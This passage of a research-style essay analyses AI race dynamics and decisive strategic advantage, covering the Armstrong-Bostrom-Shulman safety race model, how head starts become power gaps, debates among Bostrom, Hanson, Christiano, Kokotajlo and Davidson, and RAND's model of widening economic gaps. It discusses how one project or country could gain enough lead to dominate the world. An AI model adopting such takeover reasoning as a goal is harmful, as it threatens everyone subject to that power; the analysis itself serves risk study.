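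Yudkowsky included two other situations in this category. In the first, discoveries are naturally hard to share, as he thought they would be between AIs with different designs. In the second, one party can leave a sharing agreement and still win. Suppose ten laboratories each make ten discoveries a year and publish them all. If one stops publishing but keeps reading the others' work, it has 100 new discoveries a year to use, while each of the others has 90. That advantage may be harmless if gains do not compound, but it could be dangerous if they compound quickly.

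The competitive factors help show whether a technology's landscape is steep, has cliffs, or is smooth. It is steep when each advance strongly speeds up the next and little leaks to competitors. It can have a cliff when progress in design comes in a few large steps, especially if whoever finds one can quickly seize resources and defend them. It is smooth when progress comes in many small steps that do little to speed up later ones. Yudkowsky's view that nanotechnology is steep while AI has cliffs depends on further arguments about how AI improves.

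### When rivals expect a single winner

Hanson's warning about total wars implies that people can create a winner-take-all contest simply by expecting one. A country that fears such a war stops sharing, and its rivals notice and do the same. He also thought governments had wasted a lot of money on technology races, partly because they overestimate the advantage of being first.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that a prediction of a single winner can fulfil itself only in the steep landscape. In a smooth one, rivals can keep every secret and still finish close together. In a steep one, whoever makes the decisive discovery gets the option of ruling even if nobody expected it, but expectations can also change the result. Two laboratories that trust each other enough to share from the start may stay level for twenty years, while the same two could end up five to one if they are afraid to share.

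Yudkowsky seems to be right about when expectations can give someone the option of ruling. But Hanson also worried about war, and people can fight over a technology that would never have given anyone that option. If a country believes its neighbour is about to gain a decisive lead, it has a reason to attack first, even if it is wrong about the lead.

The same worry appears in recent work on AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy, and that fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible people to cut corners. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think.

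### What the expectation does to caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of how a race affects safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

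The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* times *s*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *es*/*μ* equals 1/*n*, which gives:

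$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

If this comes to 1 or more, the teams take full precautions.

A team in this model will have high enmity (*e*) if it thinks the winner will take everything, even if it doesn't hate its rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses the same payoffs in a two-player model, but describes this quantity as the size of the winner's advantage. Its title suggests that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium.

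The table gives the chance of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues when *μ* is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

With two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 0 to 50%. The technology stays the same, but each team thinks it would lose more if the other succeeded. Adding teams increases the risk in every column here, although Armstrong and colleagues found that it can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high.

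Knowing more about rivals' progress also makes the outcome more dangerous. When everyone knows everyone's capability, a leader that is only slightly ahead has to give up most of its safety to stay in front. This result concerns knowledge of how far rivals have got, not access to their discoveries. A laboratory that announces a breakthrough without explaining it gives its rivals a reason to hurry without helping them catch up.

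The risk falls when capability matters more than skipping precautions. If *μ* is 2 instead of 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 take full precautions as long as neither knows its own or the other's capability. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage, and reducing enmity through trust, joint projects and shared technology.

The percentages only illustrate how the incentives work. The model assumes that safety always costs speed, that every team is equally hostile to every other, and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different kind of model, in which fear of coming second in a race makes waiting less attractive, even though a disaster would hurt the winner and the losers alike.

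Sharing discoveries could remove much of the reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that start with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With illustrative numbers, this takes 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 months if a common rule sets how much of their computing power goes into making AI more capable.

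Gan found that the laboratories would also slow to the 69-month pace if they all published their discoveries immediately. None could then get ahead. Each laboratory's research would advance all the others, so each would bear all of the risk its own work added instead of only part of it. In practice, publication has less effect because laboratories release some findings late and keep others private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which may not publish anything in return.

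Anyone placing a technology on the scale therefore has to state what they assume about sharing. A steep technology could belong near the ordinary end if everyone publishes and near the winner-take-all end if nobody does. For a technology with a cliff, the important assumption is whether the party that makes the decisive discovery will share it, and past cooperation may be a poor predictor of that.

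## Converting a head start into a gap in power

People usually describe a head start in time, as when one laboratory is six months ahead of another. The power the leader gains from it depends on how much the leader can grow before the follower reaches the leader's current position.

### The basic relation

Suppose two countries follow the same path of growth, but one started later. The follower is now where the leader was one lag ago, so the gap between them equals the leader's growth over that period. If the leader doubles at a steady rate, then:

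$$\text{gap} = 2^{\,\text{lag}/\text{doubling time}}$$

With a lag of six months and a doubling time of one month, the leader doubles six times before the follower reaches the level where the leader started, so the gap is a factor of 2 to the sixth power, or 64. At the world economy's present doubling time of about fifteen years, six months is a thirtieth of a doubling, and the gap is a factor of about 1.02.

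Using Hanson's estimates of past growth, Bostrom calculates that another jump in the growth rate as large as the last two would make the world economy double about every two weeks. At that rate an economy would double thirteen times in six months, so a country with a six-month lead would have an economy about 8,200 times as large as its follower's.

A gap like this lasts only while growth stays fast. If the leader reaches a ceiling, the follower reaches the same ceiling six months later and the gap disappears. The leader would have to use its advantage before then, or find a way to make it permanent.

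A much smaller gap can still decide some contests. With a doubling time of one year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as large as its rival. In Tullock's contest formula, the leader then gets about 59% of the prize if the exponent is 1 and about 97% if it is 10. The doubling time and the lag therefore determine the gap in size, but estimating the gap in power also requires knowing how sensitive the contest is to a lead.

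### Whether the lag shrinks too

The enormous gaps above come from keeping the lag at six months while growth speeds up. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson instead supposed that the first mover's lead might be a fixed fraction of a doubling time. If that fraction is a tenth, the gap is a factor of 2^0.1, or about 1.07, however fast everyone grows.

| Doubling time | Gap if the lag stays at six months | Lag if it is a tenth of a doubling time | Gap with that lag |
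|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.02 | 18 months | 1.07 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 5 weeks | 1.07 |
| 1 month | 64 | 3 days | 1.07 |
| 1 week | 67 million | 17 hours | 1.07 |

Two people can therefore agree that AI will make the economy double every week and still disagree about whether the leader will be 7% larger than its follower or 67 million times as large.

History gives some support to Hanson's assumption, since lags in the spread of technology have shortened as economic growth has sped up. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, and Europeans learned to make porcelain about a thousand years after the Chinese did. Farming took thousands of years to spread, industry took hundreds, and computers took decades. But lags need not shorten in proportion to the rise in growth rates. In Agarwal and Gort's data, the wait before competitors entered an American market fell about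 tenfold, although economic growth did not speed up nearly that much.

Another reason to expect shorter lags is that if AI makes inventing a hundred times faster, it should make copying faster too. A copier does many of the same things as an inventor and starts with more clues.

Lags may not shrink as fast as growth speeds up, mainly because some steps in copying may not get any faster. Suppose it takes a follower a year to copy a machine, with six months of design work and six months of waiting for parts. If AI does the design work a hundred times faster, the whole job still takes slightly more than six months. The leader also has to wait for parts, which slows its own growth. A fixed lag is most plausible when the leader is improving software, which needs few deliveries, while the follower depends on people who have to hear about each improvement, understand it and rebuild it.

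A follower may also fall too far behind to copy the leader. Bostrom compares such a follower to a racing cyclist who has dropped too far back for the riders in front to shelter him from the wind. For example, a leader might move to a kind of computer that its rivals cannot build, and its new programs would then be useless to them even if they stole them.

The truth may be between the two assumptions. Suppose the doubling time falls 180-fold, from fifteen years to one month, while the lag falls only tenfold, from eighteen months to about eight weeks. The gap then rises from 1.07 to about 3.5, which is much larger than the normal gap between countries at the economic frontier but far smaller than 64.

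### Why starting size matters

The relation compares two parties on the same path. A small firm that wants to overpower the world also has to make up for being small. Suppose a firm produces 0.1% of world output and grows 64-fold while everyone else stands still. It now produces 6.4 units for every 99.9 produced elsewhere, or about 6% of the total. To reach half, it would have to grow about a thousandfold relative to everyone else.

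If everyone else's output stays constant, a country like the United States, with about a quarter of world output, needs only to triple its output to reach half of the world total. If its output doubles every month, this takes about seven weeks. A firm that starts with about a thousandth of world output and grows at the same rate needs ten months.

Christiano made this objection to Bostrom in a guest note for an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, published in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014). He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He added in the comments that even this would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output. He thought such an increase was conceivable but unlikely.

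One reader replied that a project need not outproduce everybody, since it might only have to defeat the main armies, or it could steal what others make. Christiano answered that a thousandfold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a very productive firm was more likely to have its property confiscated than to get away with large-scale theft. He did accept one exception, in which the world suddenly discovers that AI research is worth far more than anyone had thought. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then end up with 90% of them, because what it already owned had become more valuable.

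The output calculation is therefore a guide to how large a gap a party needs to win by size alone. A small AI project that could recruit allies, as Cortés did, would need a smaller gap, but it might have to share what it won.

### Bostrom's comparison of lags and takeoffs

Bostrom compared the lag with the length of the whole takeoff. In *Superintelligence*, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop for military or symbolic reasons. The follower was roughly 1, 4, 4, 36, 49 (for the atomic bomb) and 60 months behind. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects.

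A fast takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, so the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else begins. A slow takeoff lasts many years or decades, so several projects could go through it together and none need be far ahead. A takeoff that lasts months or a few years is about as long as the typical lag between projects, and Bostrom thought the leader might or might not finish before another project begins.

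His figures come from only six races, all between governments that kept their work secret. Companies that hire each other's engineers may have shorter lags. The comparison also applies lags from a period of ordinary growth to a takeoff that might be thousands of times faster. If Hanson is right that lags shrink in proportion as growth speeds up, a follower in a two-week takeoff might be only hours behind, and a fast takeoff would no longer favour a single winner.

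Bostrom gave some reasons why an AI project could keep its lead. Large organisations leak partly because their staff have their own interests, so a rival can bribe an employee or hire one who is unhappy. The parts of an AI system need not have separate interests, so it may not leak in this way. A leader far enough ahead might also be able to stop leaks or sabotage its competitors.

KatjaGrace notes Bostrom's point that if a takeoff accelerates, even a project that begins just behind the leader may be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, an AI's capability doubles every 18 months while people do most of the work of improving it. Once the AI contributes as much as they do, progress accelerates, and just under 18 months later the AI is a thousand times as capable.

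If a second project follows the same path one month behind, the leader is about 4% ahead when the acceleration begins. When the leader reaches a thousand times its starting level, the follower has reached about 25 times that level, so the leader is roughly 40 times as capable, although the lag is still one month. Bostrom offered the model only as an illustration, and it breaks down soon after this point because its equation gives infinite capability after 18 months.

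### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual takeoff

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that someone could get far enough ahead to rule even if takeoff is gradual. He accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage above 30%.

He started from how quickly weapons became obsolete during the industrial era. The best warships of 1850 were no match for the iron-hulled steamships of the 1860s, and those were soon obsolete too. He thought that at several points, a great power with a thirty-year lead on everyone else could have conquered the world. Germany as it was in 1939, for example, could have beaten all the countries of 1910 combined. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months should give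 the same advantage as thirty years did then.

Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo argued that a project could keep one because leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster just because AI progress did. The Soviet bomb project, for example, took four years to catch up despite its spies. AI companies could also operate on investors' money for several years without selling anything that a rival might copy.

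One commenter doubted the example of Germany because Europe could not yet have supplied enough fuel to keep its tanks running. Christiano objected that a project needs other people's inventions, computers and energy, and has to sell something to pay for them. If its technology was really valuable, a competitor that sold its own would soon have far more money to spend on research. He agreed that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he didn't think a company could.

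A few months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake that none of the commenters had caught. He had treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. Suppose a laboratory has 30 secret ideas, and its field produces 10 a year. A rival needs three years to find as many, so the laboratory is three years ahead. If the field speeds up tenfold, to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 secrets give the laboratory a lead of less than four months. It would need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

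He explained the difference with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens with two projects that keep all their discoveries secret. If the leader makes only 10% of the discoveries it uses and gets the rest from published work, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, while the time between them shrinks a great deal.

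Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader makes only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff that is ten times faster is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. This moved him much closer to Hanson's assumption. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. The correction therefore means asking how much of the progress the leader makes itself, instead of how many months ahead it is.

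### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A leader might also dominate through economic growth alone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Tom Davidson, examines whether the country that leads in AI could end up with more than 99% of world output. The essay leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop this.

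Under ordinary exponential growth, the answer is no. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow at the same rate, it remains eight times as large. Davidson's argument begins with growth that itself accelerates. If AI and robots can do nearly all human work, a country can use its output to make more workers, and these produce more output. A larger economy then grows faster. Forethought illustrates this with an equation in which *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant:

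$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - k\,Y_0\,t}$$

Suppose two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and *k* is 0.01. The larger country grows by 2% a year at first and the smaller one by 1%. After 25 years, their outputs are 4 and 1.3, so the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 3. After 45 years, their outputs are 20 and 1.8, and the ratio is 11. The smaller country stays exactly 50 years behind on the same path, but the ratio rises because the larger country's doubling time keeps shrinking. The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so the equation can only describe the period before growth meets some limit.

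The essay acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much. Davidson also considers several reasons why one country might not pull away even if AI does.

Because countries trade, a trading bloc may grow faster than any single country. If the United States has 25% of world output and all other countries trade together, their bloc has 75% and outgrows it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to win this way, at least if the others stay united. Forethought thinks the United States might pass half through its lead in AI, because Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar gain would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

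No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and replacing them would take a long time. Davidson answers that if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It might accept a few weeks of lower output if the economy was about to double every few weeks. This argument works only if both sides lose about the same proportion of their output. If a country with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its output and the others lost only one third of theirs, its share would fall to about 43%, and the others could then outgrow it. A leading country could reduce this risk by cutting its trade ties gradually.

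Davidson found diffusion the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover each technology, while followers can take apart the finished product or train their own AI on outputs from the leader's AI. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting technologies that already existed. Followers may need very little information. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that the model did better when it spent longer computing an answer, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

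The leader's companies would also have strong reasons to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by directing German workers in German factories. The first advanced robots might then be built in Germany and go on to build more robots there. If several American companies competed for this business, the factory owners might keep most of the gains. To prevent the technology from spreading this way, the American government would have to forbid sales that make its own citizens richer.

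A bloc that tried to outgrow everyone else would also set a bad precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 equal partners leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson did not think this would necessarily deter such a bloc, since a shared ideology might hold it together and a national government can prevent its own regions from breaking away.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading and so keep the lag from shrinking. In the most likely version, a group of allied democracies would extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also make such an effort.

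The essay's other argument is about unclaimed resources, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the remaining energy, which would leave its share unchanged. But if it temporarily had 90% when space became accessible, it could claim 90% of the solar system and keep that share permanently, even after other countries caught up technologically.

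A single company would have a much harder time. Davidson imagines one that has a monopoly on the best AI and owns a trillion dollars' worth of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world owns about 400 trillion dollars' worth. If the company had nine months before a rival caught up, its stock would have to double every month, reaching 512 trillion dollars, to overtake the rest of the world's. Davidson had estimated that it would at first double about once a year, and at that rate the company would have only 1.7 trillion dollars' worth after nine months. He later added that faster doubling might be more plausible if the AI had already greatly improved its own software.

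### When AIs replace the people who leak

In reply to the essay, Kokotajlo argued that diffusion would be much weaker than Davidson expected, because people leak secrets, change jobs and study rival products at a human pace. If the leading country is progressing 100 times faster than normal, it will make fifty years of normal progress in six months, and its products will be obsolete before foreign engineers have worked out how to copy them.

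He added that leaks and spying would decline. Once AIs do the research, few people need to know how the newest systems work, so there is almost nobody to bribe or hire away, and a foreign government cannot place a spy on a research staff made up entirely of AIs. He also expected a leader with better AI to be much harder to hack.

Davidson agreed about spying and hacking but thought they contributed little to diffusion compared with selling products and publishing results. He also asked why copying should speed up less than inventing if AIs were doing both. It turned out that Kokotajlo had been imagining human engineers trying to copy a superintelligence's work, whereas Davidson assumed that the followers would have powerful AI too.

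Kokotajlo answered that during a very fast takeoff, AI six months behind might be about a hundred times slower at research. Davidson accepted that copying could well be too slow with such a large difference. But he pointed out that a German company might not have to use inferior AI, because competing American companies could rent theirs to it. ASML could also wait a few months for a second AI company to catch up rather than share its knowledge cheaply.

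Kokotajlo expected the leader to keep its best AI for its own use and sell only weaker versions. Davidson thought this was most likely if a single company had the technology, and that with two or more close competitors, the government would have to stop them from selling their best AI.

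## Testing whether a gap closes or widens

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether technology would spread to followers faster than a leader could pull away. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the economist Tobias Sytsma, published by RAND in February 2026, turns this question into a test. The test compares how strongly a lead helps the leader extend it with how quickly followers reduce it.

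A temporary head start becomes a decisive economic advantage only if the lead keeps widening after the head start ends. Even then, the advantage may not last forever, because the feedback that widens the lead can weaken.

### The three equations

RAND's model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or groups of countries, and assumes that AI can do any work people do. It tracks three gaps between them: how much better the leader's AI is (the technology gap, *x*), how much more the leader uses AI in its economy (the deployment gap, *z*), and how much more computing capacity the leader has (the hardware gap, *h*).

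Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

The technology gap changes each year by:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \varphi + \lambda_x x + \beta \min(z, h)$$

Here *φ* is the leader's temporary head start in research, and *λx* is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. If *λx* is negative, the follower copies the leader faster than the leader can pull away. At −0.14, for example, the gap halves about every five years if nothing else affects it. If *λx* is positive, the leader's better AI helps it improve its AI faster than the follower can copy. The last term is learning by doing, with strength *β*. A leader that uses AI more widely collects more data and experience, which improve its technology. It can learn only from AI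 that it has the hardware to run, so the term uses the smaller of *z* and *h*.

The deployment gap changes by:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \xi + \rho x + \lambda_z z - \tau \max(z - h, 0)$$

Here *ξ* is the leader's temporary head start in deployment, and *ρ* is how strongly better technology leads to wider use. The term *λz* represents the follower's catching up and is always negative in the simulations. The last term applies only when the leader's lead in deployment exceeds its lead in hardware, and *τ* is how strongly the hardware shortage then holds deployment back.

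The hardware gap changes by:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \psi + \mu y + \lambda_h h$$

The leader's temporary head start in hardware is *ψ*. The income gap is *y*, and *μ* measures how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. The follower catches up in hardware at the rate *λh*. If investors quickly build the factories and machines that better technology makes worthwhile, the income gap is *x* + *z* when hardware is ample and *x* + *h* when it is scarce.

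### With ample hardware

To find out what happens after the head start, we can set *φ*, *ξ* and *ψ* to zero. With ample hardware, the gap then widens if either of these is true:

$$\lambda_x + \lambda_z > 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \beta\rho > \lambda_x \lambda_z$$

The product *βρ* is the strength of a loop in which better AI leads to wider use, which in turn improves the AI. When *λx* and *λz* are both negative, their product measures how strongly copying and catching up work against the loop.

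In RAND's "stable gap" example, *λx*, *λz* and *λh* are all −0.15, *β* is 0.2, *ρ* is 0.4 and *μ* is 0.05. With ample hardware, the gap widens because *βρ* (0.08) exceeds *λx* × *λz* (0.0225).

The technology gap widens because learning by doing adds more to it than copying removes. A technology gap of 1 adds 0.4 a year to the deployment gap, which also shrinks by 15% a year. If the technology gap stayed at 1, the deployment gap would settle at 0.4 divided by 0.15, or about 2.67. Learning by doing would then add 0.2 times 2.67, or about 0.53 a year, to the technology gap, while copying would remove only 0.15.

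Each gap would close on its own, but together they grow, with both eventually doubling about every five years. Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling a gap squares the corresponding ratio. At that rate, a leader's AI that is 1.5 times as good as a rival's would be about 2.25 times as good after five years and about 5 times as good after ten.

### With scarce hardware

When hardware is scarce, the leader can extend its lead in deployment only by extending its lead in hardware, which it pays for out of its extra income. If capital adjusts quickly, the gap widens when:

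$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

It also widens if *λx* + *λh* + *μ* is positive.

In the stable-gap example, *βμ* is 0.010, which is less than −0.15 times −0.10, or 0.015, so the gap closes. A technology gap of 1 now adds only 0.05 a year to the hardware gap. The hardware gap loses 15% each year but regains 5% because extra hardware brings in income, for a net loss of 10%. If the technology gap stayed at 1, the hardware gap would settle at 0.05 divided by 0.10, or 0.5. Learning by doing would then add 0.10 a year to the technology gap, which is less than the 0.15 that copying removes.

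A chip shortage can therefore change a technology's place on the scale, even if the AI and the speed of copying stay the same. In this example the gap halves only about every thirty years, so the follower would still be well behind after two decades.

The gap would not keep widening with ample hardware either. The leader's deployment gap would grow to more than three times its hardware gap, and hardware would become scarce unless the leader could get more elsewhere.

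Scarce hardware can protect the follower, but it can also keep the follower out, which RAND calls a hardware moat. If *μ* rises from 0.05 to 0.07, *βμ* becomes 0.014 and the other side of the inequality falls to 0.012, so the gap widens. On RAND's scale, that increase in *μ* is roughly the difference between putting 5% and 7% of national income into AI infrastructure.

The table shows both comparisons for the stable gap and three other examples from the report. In each cell, the gap widens if the number on the left is larger.

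| Example | *λx* | Ample hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.005 against 0.0625: closes | 0.0005 against 0.06: closes |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.08 against 0.0225: widens | 0.010 against 0.015: closes |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.81 against 0.04: widens | 0.09 against 0.02: widens |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.10 | 0.01 against −0.01: widens | 0.015 against 0.005: widens |

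In the development flywheel, the follower copies faster than in the stable gap, but *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, so wide use improves the technology faster than copying spreads it.

If capital adjusts slowly and hardware is ample, the income gap takes longer to appear, but the test for whether it widens is the same. If hardware is scarce instead, the gap closes only if the comparison above favours the follower and some further conditions hold.

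### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, capital adjusted either quickly or slowly, and each run covered 20 years. He focused mainly on runs in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's while the gap was still widening. Two economies that start with equal incomes reach a hundredfold gap if one grows about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years.

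The two sides converged in 20% to 24% of runs, and the leader reached the hundredfold gap in 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of capital. In the remaining runs the gap was widening, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's, so a lead can reinforce itself for two decades without becoming very large.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. With fast-adjusting capital, the share of runs with a hundredfold gap rose from 46% after a three-month head start to 62% after a two-year one. The share of runs that converged hardly changed, as expected, because the test for convergence doesn't use the size of the head start.

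The leader reached the hundredfold gap in 2,024 runs, and *λx* was positive in 1,942 of them, or 96%. Of the other 82 runs, 80 reached the gap through reinvestment in hardware and only 2 through the loop between technology and deployment alone. That loop rarely produces an extreme gap by itself because a hardware shortage soon limits the growth of deployment.

When *λx* was positive, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years, and the fastest cases took about 3. In the other cases, RAND gives a median of about 14.5 years.

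### Whether a follower can act late

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower responds only once the leader has five times its income. In a policy he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains. This slows the leader's research and makes it harder to turn income into hardware. In ecosystem containment, the follower tries to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI.

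The table shows how often each policy averted a hundredfold gap within the 20 years, among runs that would otherwise have reached one.

| Policy | Strength | *λx* positive | *λx* negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 1% | 19% |

When AI progress reinforced itself and strong denial failed to avert the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average.

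RAND concludes that acting early matters more than acting strongly. This fits the self-reinforcing cases, in which strong denial worked about 25% of the time if the follower started early enough. It fits the other cases less well, because even at a fivefold gap, strong denial worked 93% of the time and weak denial only 30%, and strong denial worked almost as well then as it did earlier.

The low success rate in self-reinforcing cases also depends on how much the policy lowers *λx*. Strong denial lowers it by only 0.06, so if *λx* starts at 0.25, it is still 0.19 afterwards, and the technology gap still reinforces itself. A policy that stopped the leader from using AI in its research might work much better. But the simulation assumes that a country with a fifth of the leader's income can still impose strict controls on it, which may be too optimistic.

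### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew *λx* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five eighths of that range is positive, so in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, a technology lead reinforces itself by assumption. Given the ranges for the other values, any positive *λx* makes the gap widen, so most of the divergence comes from the choice of range.

The leader reached a hundredfold gap in about 78% of the runs with a positive *λx*, but in only about 5% of the rest. More than half of the runs with a negative *λx* converged. Giving self-reinforcement a one-in-ten chance, while keeping all the other ranges, would lower the overall share of runs with a hundredfold gap from about 51% to about 13%.

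The upper limit of 0.50 depends on several guesses. RAND starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in performance every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. It supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast for the leader, adding about 4.2 a year. It then assumes that half of the software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after copying. The result is about 0.53, which RAND rounds down to 0.50. If only a tenth of the extra speed remained, the limit would be about 0.21.

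This calculation also seems to contain a mismatch. It gives the amount by which the leader's technology would outgrow the follower's each year, but *λx* should be that amount divided by the existing gap. The two are equal only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

Head starts can also be large. With a two-year head start and values in the middle of RAND's ranges, the technology and deployment gaps would each reach about 1 before any feedback or copying. If capital adjusts quickly, the leader would already have about seven times the follower's income at that point.

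RAND presents the simulations as a study of how such competition behaves and warns against treating them as forecasts. The shares show which outcomes are possible under RAND's assumptions. The test is more useful because anyone can run it with different values.

### Copying that changes with the gap

Because the model is linear, *λx* stays the same however large the gap becomes, which can produce absurd results. Suppose a leader's AI is 1.5 times as good as the follower's, *λx* is 0.50 and nothing else affects the gap. After about five years, the leader's AI would be a hundred times as good, and after twenty, the ratio would be almost 4,000 digits long. The equations can show whether a small gap will close or widen, but they can't predict how large it will become.

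Copying may get stronger as the gap grows, because a follower that is further behind has more to copy and more reason to do so. RAND acknowledges that the gap would then level off at a very large but finite size instead of growing forever. For example, if self-reinforcement increases the technology gap by 10% a year and copying reduces it by 2% a year for each unit of the gap, the two balance at a gap of 5, where the leader's AI is about 148 times as good as the follower's. If copying instead reduces it by 5% a year per unit, they balance at a gap of 2, where the leader's AI is about 7 times as good.

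Copying could also get weaker if the follower, like Bostrom's cyclist, drops too far back. A gap that looked likely to close while it was small could then start to widen.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) treats the follower's own research separately from its copying. In one scenario, the follower starts six months behind and closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month by copying. Copying at first provides 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because there is less left to copy as the gap shrinks.

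Over a year, Gan's rate of copying corresponds to about −1.28, more than four times the fastest rate RAND tested. If *λx* were −1.28 in the stable-gap example, *λx* × *λz* would be 0.192, well above the 0.08 from the loop, and the gap would close even with ample hardware. The comparison is rough because the two models measure capability differently and *λx* also includes self-reinforcement. Gan also chose the rate to match an assumed scenario instead of measuring it. Still, RAND's wide range may leave out fast copying.

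### Measuring self-reinforcement

The most important thing to measure is whether *λx* is positive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a way to estimate part of the answer. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when better AI would keep speeding up AI progress without any more staff or computers. This happens if the product of three responses is greater than 1:

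1. How much algorithms improve when research effort rises. Recent data suggest that both roughly triple each year, which puts this at about 1.
2. How much research effort effectively rises when AI becomes more capable. This is the least certain of the three.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. This is about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

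The middle number therefore has to be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the increase has been about 9% per point since early 2025. In that time, the AI company Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and its engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Sixteen increases of 9% compound to about a fourfold increase. The engineers probably overestimated the benefit, so the true average is probably below 9%. But the benefit of each point seems to be rising, so the average since early 2025 may understate the current increase per point.

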